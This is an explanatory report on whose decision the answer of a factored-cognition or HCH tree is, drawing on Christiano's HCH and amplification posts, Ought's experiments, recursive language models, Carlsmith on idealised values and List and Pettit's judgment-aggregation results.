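# Whose decision is the answer produced by a factored-cognition or HCH tree?

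## How a tree of small judgements produces one answer

Factored cognition is a way of doing complex thinking through many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone with little context. A person who receives a hard question splits it into easier ones and hands them to others, who may split them again. Each person returns an answer to whoever asked, until the first person can answer the original question. This arrangement is a decomposition tree, and each point where one person or model receives a question and returns an answer is a node. The person at the first node, who gives the final answer, is the top-level overseer. HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised tree in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of himself, who can do the same.

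Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, developed factored cognition and HCH to supervise work too large for one person to check. In a tree, each person judges one small step and nobody needs to see the whole. The tree's final answer may therefore rest on thousands of judgements, of which the top-level overseer has seen a handful. One could credit the decision to the person whom the tree copies, the group of people who worked in it, or the designers who wrote its rules, or one could say that nobody decided. The people who proposed these trees wrote mostly about whether they would be capable and safe, and few writers have directly asked who owns a tree's answer. Most of the arguments about ownership come from philosophy, logic and law, so applying them to a tree takes an extra step.

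### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

*Factored Cognition*, an overview of a research project at the non-profit Ought, starts from the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. There are many of these, but they exclude, for example, a question about supersymmetry for someone who has never studied it. Suppose the person can also delegate up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of himself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as he is and has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that he sees its answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification, where amplification means making an overseer more capable by letting them delegate sub-questions to assistants. One step turns 15 minutes of thought into a little over 25 hours. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the total is about 2,525 hours, while the original person still spends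 only 15 minutes.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as an example. The person who receives it asks, as one sub-question, what 300 × 5019 is. A separate worker answers that sub-question in a fresh workspace, returning 1,505,700 without learning what the number is for. The first person adds the product of 51 and 5019 and returns 1,761,669. Any competent tree would return the same product, so whose decision it is becomes contentious only when the sub-questions call for judgement.

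Christiano described the limiting case, in which the delegation never has to stop. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that he first published on 29 January 2016, imagined a man called Hugh who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if Hugh had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. If H(Q, M) stands for the answer that Hugh gives to question Q when he can put questions to a machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

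HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH), for every question Q.

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", a claim that matters most to the view that the answer belongs to Hugh. Rafael Harth, commenting under the post, pointed out that the definition doesn't specify which human is copied or how long each copy has to think. He therefore reads HCH as a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and time. Nobody can build any of them, because each needs unlimited copies of the same person and has to freeze each copy's clock while the copies below him work.

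The equation has HCH on both sides, and other readers asked how the process ends. Richard Kennaway observed that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect simulation of Hugh must do the same, and nobody does any work. A reader called Vaniver replied that Hugh needs a policy of answering what he can and splitting whatever is too complicated. If Hugh could prove a conjecture given lemmas A, B and C, he sends each lemma to a separate copy of himself. The copy who gets lemma A may need three lemmas of his own, and somewhere further down the tree a copy can write out the proof himself. Kennaway then generalized the condition, saying that Hugh must ask only questions smaller than the one he holds, under an ordering in which no chain of ever smaller questions goes on forever.

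Christiano conceded that if Hugh breaks that condition, several different machines satisfy the equation, so HCH is not uniquely defined even after one has specified who Hugh is. The reader cousin_it had suggested one such machine, which returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into returning the same answer. In such a case, Hugh's character does not determine what the tree returns, which makes it harder to call the answer his.

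### One day out of 1.1 billion

cousin_it also asked what HCH could do under limits, and proposed a tree of 10 levels in total, in which each person has one day to think and may put 10 questions to the next level down. Christiano guessed that this would be "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity. He hedged the guess in several ways. It depends on the human, most people are less optimistic, and he assumed that the nodes can use pointers, which are references to stored material that a node may open or pass along unopened. cousin_it was doubtful, given that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

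The size of this tree is easy to work out. The top level has 1 person, the next has 10, the one after that 100, and the tenth has 10⁹. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111 people,

each working for a day. That is about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years of one person's work. Nine-tenths of it happens at the bottom level, among people who have nobody to ask. The top-level overseer supplies one day, slightly less than a billionth of the labour.

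The top-level overseer still matters, despite doing only a small part of the work. According to Ought's taxonomy, if the human at the top of any recursive scheme of this kind makes a serious mistake, the overall answer will be wrong. A careless worker far down the tree does damage only if the people above fail to catch the error. A person's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to their power over the result, and any account of whose decision the answer is must be clear about whether it is based on work or power.

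### Amplify, distil, repeat

Nobody can hire a billion people for a day. Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at the answers such a tree would give without ever running the tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set it out for a human expert H and a machine-learning model X:

1. Amplify. H receives a question Q and thinks of a sub-question that would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds H decides how to answer Q in the light of what came back. The composite system of H and several copies of X has the name Amplify^H(X).
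2. Distil. The trainers take the questions together with the answers that the composite system gave, and train X to give those answers directly, with no sub-questions in between. Distillation is this step of teaching a model to reproduce what the amplified overseer produced.
3. Repeat. H now works with the improved X, so the composite system gives somewhat better answers than before, and X has a new target to learn.

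X starts by answering at random, so H does best to ignore it, and the first round teaches X only what H can answer alone. In the second round H can consult copies of X that have learned that much, and in each later round X learns to match H assisted by better copies. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, uses the example of a personal assistant. H gives one copy of the model the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and a third the household budget, then combines what they return. A reader of that post calculated that if H consults two copies each time, X ends up imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans after n rounds, which is the sum above with 2 in place of 10. With ten copies each time, and if the training worked perfectly, ten rounds would reach the 1.1 billion.

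Two features of the method bear on who owns the answer. First, Christiano and colleagues do not consult H for every training example. They train a second model, the "human predictor" H′, to imitate how H asks sub-questions and combines the answers, and they use H′ in place of H to generate X's training data. Second, the final product does not contain the tree. Each round carries out a single step of decomposition, the trainers discard the hierarchy afterwards, and the finished model may solve a problem quite differently from how H would have. The user therefore receives one model's reply and has no individual nodes to question.

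That paper gives some evidence for the method, but the evidence is narrow. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the model learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Depending on the puzzle, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. But H in these experiments was a hand-coded algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

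### Who sits at the nodes

So far the word "person" has covered three different arrangements, and arguments that hold for one can fail for another.

In HCH proper, a copy of the same person occupies every node. The copies share his knowledge, values and blind spots, so their answers can differ only because they received different questions and messages. Ben Pace's short forum entry, *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes humans consulting "simulations of themselves", and "simulation" is a fair word for something that exists only as a definition.

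Real experiments have used many people. Ought (2020) recruited participants to evaluate separate steps of arguments about movie reviews. Real workers have to wait for sub-answers, a practical problem that the thought experiment hides. Ought considered three remedies in its taxonomy. The organisers can stop a worker's clock while he waits, but this gives him extra time to think and defeats the purpose of short tasks. They can have one worker handle everything up to the first sub-question and a different worker take over from the notes. Or they can make the worker write, in advance, a simple program that will combine the answers. Ought preferred to change workers, and accepted losing whatever the first one had in mind but did not write down. In such a tree even a single node is the work of several people, so "the person at the top" may not refer to any one person.

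The nodes can also hold trained models. Christiano's post already contains a version of HCH in which an algorithm predicts what a human would say if the human could consult the algorithm's own predictions. Today's systems have mostly dropped the human from the definition. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a "root" model work on a text far too long for it to read. The root is first given only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for getting at the rest. It then writes code that splits the text and calls models on the pieces. They used GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini below. On a task that requires combining pairs of entries from across a document, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, while the recursive system scored 43.9 with no sub-calls, 58.0 with one level of them and 76.0 with three. On questions about a code repository,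 however, the score rose to 66.0 at two levels and fell back to 58.0 at three.

How the root finishes matters more directly to whose decision the answer is than the scores do. The root stops by storing its answer in a named variable, and the system returns whatever that variable holds. The stored text can be longer than the root can read at once, so the root can give an answer it has never read in full. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which a model opens a fresh local context for each subproblem, sees only that context while working on it, and returns only the answer to the level above.

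*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) goes further and splits a task into the smallest steps possible. The task is a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that takes more than a million steps. A model that errs on 1% of steps should fail after about a hundred. To prevent this, the system has several model calls vote on each step until one answer leads by a set margin, and it discards replies that show warning signs of error. It completed the task without a mistake.

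The voting scheme is an aggregation rule, which turns several answers into one. In trees of models, somebody usually writes such rules in advance, along with the program for splitting the task, which Ought's tutorial on factored cognition calls a "recipe". A designer may also restrict what the nodes can see, as in low-bandwidth oversight, where each node can see only messages from a small, fixed set.

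### A grant that passes three panels

An invented example shows how much the assembled answer can differ from the judgements that went into it. A foundation funds a project only if the project works (A), is good value (B) and does no harm (C). Nine checkers sit in three panels of three. Each panel judges one of the three questions by majority, without seeing the other two, and reports yes or no to the top-level overseer.

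The checkers are of three types, and each panel has one of each type:

| | Works (A) | Good value (B) | No harm (C) | Would fund the project if deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Type 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Type 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Panel's verdict | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | |

All three panels say yes, so the foundation makes the grant. Yet each of the nine checkers believes that the project fails one of the three conditions, and would have said no if the foundation had asked them the whole question.

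This could not happen in HCH proper, as long as a copy's beliefs do not depend on which question he receives. If all nine checkers were copies of a type 1 person, the panel on harm would vote no 3 to 0 and the tree would refuse the grant, just as he would. The split requires judges who differ, so the example applies to trees of many people, or of models that answer differently from one another.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a human comparing two designs for a public transit system by asking sub-questions about their usefulness, total cost and possible risks. They add that combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks to accept. Whether the top-level overseer can make those judgements depends on the tree's rules.

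A bound top must apply a fixed rule to the answers received. The foundation's rule is "fund only if all three panels say yes", so any bound top who receives three yeses has to fund the project. A free top may give any answer, and so could refuse the grant despite the three yeses, or ask one more sub-question, such as how the votes were split, and reconsider on learning that every panel was divided. The free top may also accept the panels' answers, in which case the foundation's records would look the same as if the top had been bound.

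The expert H in iterated amplification is a free top, because H decides how to answer after seeing the sub-answers. The worker in Ought's proposal who writes a combining program in advance is an intermediate case, because she chooses the rule but must follow it once the sub-answers arrive.

### Four tests of whose decision it is

People who disagree about whose decision an assembled answer is are often asking different questions. Four tests help to separate these questions. The tests are this report's own way of sorting the views, and the literature on HCH does not use these names for them.

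The source test identifies whose judgement supplied the content of the answer. In the grant example, the checkers supplied the beliefs about effectiveness, value and harm, while whoever wrote the foundation's criteria supplied the idea that these are the three things that matter.

A person controls the answer if a different choice by that person would have changed it. When the top is bound and the panels split 2 to 1, any one of the six checkers who voted yes could have stopped the grant by voting no, but the three who voted no could not have changed the outcome. If every panel had been unanimous, no single checker could have changed it. A free top could have changed the outcome in either case, but a bound top could not.

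The endorsement test is whether anyone would accept the answer after seeing everything. All nine checkers would reject the grant that their votes produced, unless the full file changed their minds. A free top who read the file might or might not accept the grant, since the example does not specify what the top believes.

Under the assignment test, the decider is whoever a rule names as the decider. If the foundation's statutes say that the director makes grants, then the grant is the director's decision, even if another rule left the director no choice but to follow the panels.

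## The view that the answer belongs to the person who is copied

If every node in a tree holds a copy of the same man, Hugh, it is natural to call the tree's answer his, because he decided how to split the question, answered the pieces and put them together. Someone who takes advice from a staff or a committee acts partly on other people's judgement, but Hugh in HCH takes advice only from copies of himself.

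Christiano tied HCH to a person's "enlightened judgment", with the caveat that the definition had plenty of problems. His claim was about judgement rather than ownership. The ownership view adds that a person's enlightened judgement is his own, and concludes that HCH's answer is Hugh's because it is Hugh's enlightened judgement. The objections mostly dispute the premise that HCH's answer is Hugh's enlightened judgement.

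### More help from himself

Christiano made the fullest case for that idea in an earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*. He starts from the fact that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. The length of a flight, for example, depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on each member. Ideally, a person would first learn the right answer to every related question. But the person has no source of right answers, so Christiano imagines the next best thing, an oracle that answers any question with the person's own considered judgement. He defines that judgement as what the person would write after a few days on the question, with access to the same oracle.

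In symbols, J is a function that answers questions, and R[J] is the function that returns what Christiano himself would answer if he had a few days and could call J as often as he liked. R[J] should in some sense be at least as good as J, because he has J to work with. J reflects his considered judgement when

J = R[J],

which means that further reflection with J's help leaves J's answers as they were. Philosophers call such a state a reflective equilibrium. The equation that defines HCH is the same one in different letters.

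Christiano's setup repeats the same days with the same person in the same surroundings, and changes only the question and the oracle's behaviour. No copy has therefore led a separate life that might have given him different opinions. Each is relying on work that he did himself at another time, as people ordinarily do. A man who fills in his tax return over four evenings relies on Thursday on totals that he worked out on Monday and could no longer reproduce, and we would still call the return his. HCH differs in having far more sessions of work, which happen in parallel.

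Two details of the post complicate the case. During his few days the person may consult a friend, so other people's judgement can influence the answer. Also, the program Christiano describes asks for the person's help with only 1% of questions. For the other 99%, a very powerful prediction algorithm supplies what he would have said, which Christiano presents as a convenience for someone tired of making decisions. If the predictions are accurate, the answers still belong to him under the source test, since their content is his. But he has less control, because he can change the predicted answers only through the 1% he answers himself, which the predictor learns from.

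### From centuries of reflection to an assistant that tries

The idea is older than HCH. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out, instead of stating it. The proposal, as summarised in a critical essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, is to model a single human brain mathematically and specify an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's goal is whatever the brain comes up with. Nobody could run the calculation, but it defines the goal just as "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" defines a number that nobody has counted. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did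 not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

In that plan one man thinks for centuries, and the conclusion belongs to him roughly as a scholar's late views belong to the scholar. HCH instead uses many copies of a person who each think for days, and most of the difficulty in deciding whose answer it is comes from that change.

Christiano later criticised the 2012 definition because an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about anything so abstract. He also objected that it relies on hypothetical people in very strange circumstances, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions unlike ours. In his revised version, people delegate to successors who live in the real world under an AI's protection, and he asks each of them only what they want their own future to look like. Ideally none of them could tell that the AI was merely reasoning about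 them. The final judgement then comes from a series of people who resemble us, and the first person in the series has no special claim to it.

Christiano's best-known later aim is weaker still. In the sense he came to prefer, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. An assistant can meet that standard and still be mistaken, and it needs no theory of what the operator would conclude after long reflection. A system built to this standard acts for Hugh as a solicitor acts for a client, and even a solicitor's well-meant advice is not the client's own opinion. Anyone who says that a tree's answer *is* Hugh's judgement has to defend the stronger claim about enlightened judgement, because the weaker aim doesn't support it.

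### Three readings of HCH

Whether this claim comes up depends on what a writer takes HCH to be. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three readings. It first rejects the idea that HCH explains a natural phenomenon, as a theory of lightning does, because we have no enlightened judgements to check such a theory against.

HCH can be read as a philosophical abstraction that tidies up people's vague intuitions about enlightened judgement, such as that it should draw on many perspectives and change only when new information arrives. A researcher who reads HCH this way tests it by looking for cases where it conflicts with those intuitions. Shimi takes an example from Joe Collman, who discussed a related scheme in which AI systems debate before a human judge. Collman argued that a judge who cares about the world will reward the most valuable information and ignore the question. If Hugh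 is altruistic enough, his copies might likewise return a cure for a cancer when someone asked about a bus timetable. That answer would express Hugh's values very well without being his judgement on the question.

HCH can also be what Shimi calls an intermediary alignment scheme, somewhere between a pure ideal and a training method. He compares it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what a person would want if he had all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood his own biases. That ideal sets a target but doesn't show how to build anything, while HCH has a structure that engineers can approximate. People who take this approach, including Ought in its movie-review experiments, assume that HCH's answer is the one we want and ask how closely they can approximate it and with how few resources.

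In the remaining reading, HCH is a model of computation, like a Turing machine. Abram Demski, for instance, recast it as a kind of oracle machine that can answer questions about itself. The human becomes a black box with assumed properties, and Shimi suggests the letters might as well stand for "Oracles Consulting OCO".

Only someone who treats HCH as an abstraction of enlightened judgement has to argue that the answer is Hugh's, since the engineer assumes it and the theorist leaves Hugh out of the model. So a proof about what HCH can compute, or an experiment showing that a tree gets good answers, does little to support the claim that the answer is Hugh's, although both are good reasons to be interested in trees. Shimi has also pointed out a drawback of HCH having a structure: extrapolated volition matches what the person would want on reflection by definition, whereas somebody has to show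 that HCH does.

### A billion days and one long life

Each copy of Hugh in an HCH tree thinks for only an hour or a day, then passes on a message and stops, so the tree as a whole looks more like a very large office than a mind. This undermines the obvious argument that the answer is Hugh's, which is that HCH amounts to Hugh thinking for a very long time. Several alignment researchers have described HCH that way, and a critic in one forum discussion asked where the idea came from.

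One defender answered with the example of a house hunt. Suppose Hugh would consider 200 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, and cares about 20 things, such as safety and price. He could check all 120,000 combinations himself if he had long enough. With enough clones, he could instead have each of them check one feature of one neighbourhood, have others form an overall view of each neighbourhood, and run a knockout tournament between the neighbourhoods in which he makes the final choice. The two procedures seem to do the same job.

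If the question is what Hugh thinks now, the clones may even have a better claim to answer for him than his own much older self. A man who spent forty years touring neighbourhoods would change along the way, and might end up caring about noise and hardly at all about price. The clones all start with the tastes Hugh has this morning.

Rafael Harth answers doubts like the critic's by arguing that one long-lived thinker splits problems up too. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in his head works out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 and adds them. Someone choosing a present asks himself what his friend's hobbies are and what she has complained about lately. So splitting can't be the difference between a node with an hour and a man with a hundred years. Both also choose each new sub-question in light of the last answer.

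Harth didn't conclude that the two are equivalent, though. He found two other differences that led him to doubt that HCH would be superintelligent. A node can switch between posing a question and using the answer only a limited number of times, and everything that passes between nodes has to be converted into text and back. If a subtree does 1,000 hours of thinking, the person at the node above has only read a message and hasn't done that thinking himself.

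The limit on switching matters because good sub-questions come from understanding, and understanding comes from earlier answers. Harth models this by letting each answer raise a thinker's progress by a fixed fraction c of the progress so far, so that after t questions progress has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose a node has time for 50 questions in his hour and gains 10% from each excellent answer. His progress grows about 117-fold by the end of the hour. Suppose the long-lived thinker, who has to answer everything himself in a few seconds, gains a thousandth as much, or 0.01% a question. He overtakes the node after about 47,700 questions, which take about 130 hours at ten seconds each, and he still has most of a century left. The node could ask the tree what to ask next, but on Harth's account finding the perfect question is about as hard as solving the problem. So beyond some level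 of difficulty, a node fails even when every answer from below is perfect.

As Harth says, the model is crude because real progress comes in jumps, and the numbers here are only illustrative. But the model gives a reason to expect that on hard questions the tree would reach a different answer from the long-lived Hugh, or no answer at all. How often this happens is an empirical question that nobody can settle with copies.

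The defenders conceded part of the critic's point. One said that the equivalence need not be literally true, because the argument for safety only needs a large team of non-expert copies to be as capable as an expert. That may be enough for safety, but it doesn't support the claim that the answer is Hugh's, because a team as capable as an expert may conclude something Hugh never would. Christiano replied that one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. He added that people presume a human who thinks for a long time keeps his values, but that this can't be presumed without argument for HCH, or for a man who somehow lived ten thousand years.

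### More than one Hugh-like machine

A different objection starts from Christiano's concession that several machines may satisfy the definition of HCH. Suppose that Hugh, when asked whether he should forgive his brother, puts the same question to the machine and repeats its answer. A machine that says yes fits the definition exactly, because Hugh with that machine says yes, and a machine that says no fits for the same reason. The two machines give opposite advice but match the same man, with the same habits, equally well, so neither answer can count as his enlightened judgement more than the other.

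Asking better questions would reduce the problem for Hugh, but cousin_it's worry about a "universal answer" that every copy repeats does not depend on Hugh being lazy. His other example was a machine irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated. Christiano himself had recognized the danger. In *Implementing our considered judgment* he imagines a virus V, an answer that, once he reads it, leads him to answer whatever he is working on with V. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that J = R[J] has at least one solution, but it does not rule out V as one.

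He thought V itself unlikely. He can answer some questions without help, and he probably wouldn't answer those by writing down a complicated virus. It is also unclear whether any text has such power over him. Weaker versions worried him more. If copies search through huge numbers of possible answers, they may find one that is very persuasive and false, and its effects could spread through related questions without copying themselves perfectly. A milder case can arise in chess, where a copy who explores the game without noticing that positions can repeat may find that the values of two positions depend on each other, so that any value is consistent.

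As remedies, Christiano proposed scrutinizing each step extremely closely or, failing that, allowing only questions that aren't circular. He replied to cousin_it that if there is a bad solution, "you need to do work to rule it out", and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

In a tree with a lowest level, the copies there have nobody to ask, so Hugh's character alone determines what they say. Their answers determine what the copies one level up hear and therefore say, and so on to the top. cousin_it's tree of ten levels, for example, has exactly one solution for any given Hugh. A false but persuasive argument might still travel up the tree, but in that case Hugh is someone it would persuade.

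The objection still applies to the infinite ideal and to systems that learn from their own predictions. If a predictor settles on the answer V, Hugh reads V and writes V, so the prediction comes true and training has no error to correct. Someone has to steer such a system towards a good solution. If Hugh does this himself, by resolving to ask only smaller questions, the result is still plausibly his. But if engineers do it, by choosing training data until the system behaves well, they have picked one of several Hugh-like machines, and Hugh's character can't explain why he got that one.

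### Whether Hugh would accept the answer

Even if the solution is unique, Hugh might look at the answer and everything that led to it and disown it. Christiano thought it was unclear whether versions of HCH that could be built would keep reflecting the human's judgement. He saw a tension between reflecting that judgement and being capable. A guarded Hugh, who refuses to follow strange arguments, gets less out of the tree but is more likely to get something that serves his interests. Christiano left open whether a prudent human can have both, and placed his hopes in a human who is "suitably prudent and wise".

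The versions of HCH differ in how much Hugh contributes. One uses an algorithm's predictions of Hugh, so it at least aims at what he would say himself. In the version Christiano calls max-HCH, an algorithm searches for the output that Hugh, with help from the same algorithm, would rate most highly, so Hugh rates the answers but does not write them. Christiano guessed that max-HCH could probably be as capable as the algorithm inside it and that the predicting version probably couldn't. If he was right, the most capable version is the one in which Hugh contributes the least content.

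In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. He thinks there is a good chance that adults are above some threshold, since an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the reply. But the child's tree satisfies J = R[J] as well as anyone's, because the equation requires only that the person who is copied, with the machine's help, gives the machine's answer. Meeting that requirement is a kind of endorsement, but the virus V meets it too.

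The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general version of this point in an essay about idealised values. He criticises a popular view in ethics that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Idealising is easy for a robot programmed to maximise paperclips, because one can make the robot cleverer without changing its goal. People have a tangle of desires, principles and habits, and idealisation is supposed to produce coherent values from it, so there is nothing independent to check the result against. Different procedures can then give different values, and so can the same procedure if it presents the same books and experiences in a different order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him. Before reading it he would call it brainwashing, and afterwards he would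 say that it had opened his eyes. It is unclear whether his idealisation should include reading it.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right procedure for idealising a person. The most attractive is to appeal to full information, but facts alone don't settle how to trade one value against another. The second is to follow the person's actual preferences about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken. The third is to follow the person's idealised preferences, but that assumes we already know how to idealise them, and a procedure that turned someone into a paperclip maximiser could easily leave them grateful for it. Carlsmith also considers something close to a tree, in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while further copies check every step. He finds that he can always ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

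Carlsmith's argument applies to HCH with little change, though he was not writing about it. HCH is a family of schemes, as Harth observed, so someone must choose whether to copy Hugh at thirty or at fifty, rested or tired, and whether to give him fifteen minutes or a day. Each choice produces a different tree, and we have no reason to expect the trees to give the same answers to questions of value. The tree can't make these choices, because they have to be made before it runs. Hugh could make them himself, which would strengthen his claim to the answer, but he would be relying on his ordinary, unenlightened judgement.

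Still, Carlsmith allows that many idealised versions of a person could agree about a good deal, and that probably none of them wants to spend its life eating bricks. Where nearly every reasonable tree of Hughs gives the same answer, it seems fair to call the answer Hugh's. Where the answers differ, Carlsmith concludes that the person has to choose now which of his hypothetical selves to listen to, and can treat them as advisers he need not obey. Christiano largely agreed in his reply to the essay, calling the idealised self a useful heuristic for what is good but not really a workable definition of it. He added that a human is not a single coherent entity, so different idealisations could strike different balances between a person's conflicting desires.

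On that account, an answer from HCH is like strong advice from a well-placed relative, and it becomes Hugh's decision when the Hugh who reads it accepts it. This seems about right for HCH proper, at least for questions that depend on values.

### Nine copies of one checker

Nine different checkers approved the foundation's grant, though each would have refused it. Replacing all nine with copies of Hugh would solve part of this problem but not all of it.

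If the three copies of Hugh on a panel read the same file, they give the same verdict, barring chance variation in how they think, so two of their votes are redundant. They no longer disagree because of temperament, background or values. If Hugh has a firm yes or no on each condition, the split that produced the grant disappears too.

The copies can disagree again once they read different things. For example, each of the three copies on the panel might read a different independent report on whether the project does harm. Hugh starts undecided. Two reports are mildly reassuring and make "no harm" twice as likely as "harm", so the two copies who read them vote yes. The third report describes a serious injury at an earlier site and makes harm ten times as likely as no harm, so that copy votes no. The panel reports yes, 2 to 1. If one Hugh had read all three reports, his odds for no harm would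 have been 2 × 2 to 10, a probability of about 29%, and he would have refused. The copies have the same values and weigh evidence the same way, but the vote doesn't take into account how strong the third report is.

Copies who read the same things can also go wrong if Hugh's beliefs come in degrees. Suppose he is 70% confident that the project meets each of the three conditions and regards the conditions as independent. Every copy on all three panels says yes, because each condition is more likely than not to be met. But the chance that the project meets all three is 0.7³, or about 34%, so Hugh would keep the money if he considered the whole question.

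Hugh at the top can avoid both mistakes if he is allowed to ask the copies for their probabilities instead of their verdicts. If he has to rely on their verdicts, he will make a grant that he would otherwise have refused, even though all the advice came from copies of himself.

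## The view that the answer belongs to the group

The foundation's nine checkers approved a grant that none of them would have made. If no one person holds the view the tree produced, perhaps the group does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of how a group can have its own view, starting from cases with the same pattern as the grant.

### Six to three, three times over

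Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts. List and Pettit (2002) take an example from that literature in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if he had a valid contract and breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable.

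Another of their examples is closer to the grant. The employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different premise, so each premise passes 2 to 1, although all three oppose the sacrifice.

Suppose the foundation had put every question to all nine of its checkers, including the final one:

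| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| The project works | 6 | 3 |
| It is good value | 6 | 3 |
| It does no harm | 6 | 3 |
| The foundation should fund it | 0 | 9 |

If the foundation followed the majority on every row, it would hold both that the project meets all the foundation's conditions for funding and that it should not fund the project. Each checker's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments taken together are not. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority of its members on every question risks contradicting itself, and to avoid the contradiction it has to overrule them on at least one question.

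The foundation's tree avoids the contradiction because nobody votes on the last row. List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, calls this the "distributed premise-based procedure". Different members specialise in different premises, the specialists on each premise decide it by majority, and the group derives its conclusion from the results. List was writing about committees, but a tree of yes-or-no questions with a bound top has the same form, repeated at every level. He thinks the procedure makes group agency especially visible, because a group that derives its conclusions from its own judgments on the premises seems to act on reasons. If the foundation asked the nine only whether to fund the project, it would refuse, and as a group it would have no view about why.

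### What no voting rule can do

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that takes each member's set of judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group, and they ask three things of it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own set is rational.
- Anonymity: only the number of people who accept a proposition matters, and not who they are.
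- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The group's set must also be rational. It must be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both), and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows logically from what it already accepts). The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all these conditions when two or more people judge at least two separate propositions and their conjunction.

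The proof is short. Take three people and two of the foundation's conditions, "works" (A) and "good value" (B):

| | A | B | A and B | Not (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no | yes |

A, B and "not (A and B)" have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat equally supported propositions alike, so it must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, then A and B together commit it to "A and B", which contradicts "not (A and B)". If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "A and B", which implies A, but it did not accept A. For a larger odd number of people, we can add pairs in which one person accepts A and B and the other rejects both. Each pair gives each of the three propositions one more supporter. An even number of people can split equally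 over "A and B", so the group must accept both it and its negation or neither.

A group that wants a rational set of judgments therefore has to give something up, and some solutions that work for a committee do not work for a tree.

Members might talk until their views fit together. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, describes one pattern of views that is enough to make the majority's judgments consistent. If the members can be placed in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. The nine checkers cannot be placed in such a line. On each condition a different type of checker disagrees with the other two, so each of the three types would need to be at an end, and a line has only two ends. Checkers in separate panels also cannot persuade each other.

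The group could also drop anonymity and adopt one member's judgments as its own. List reports a later result that this is the only kind of rule left if the other requirements stay in place. A free top who disregards the panels and decides everything would keep the foundation consistent in this way, but the answer would then belong to the top, not the group.

The group can also avoid inconsistency by requiring more than a simple majority. With four propositions to vote on, List and Pettit's result guarantees consistency if the group endorses only what more than three-quarters of its members accept. Any four groups of that size share at least one member, who would have to hold all four judgments at once. If all nine checkers voted on everything, the threshold would be seven. The refusal would pass 9 to 0, but none of the three conditions would reach the threshold, so the foundation would turn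 the project down without a collective view on any of them.

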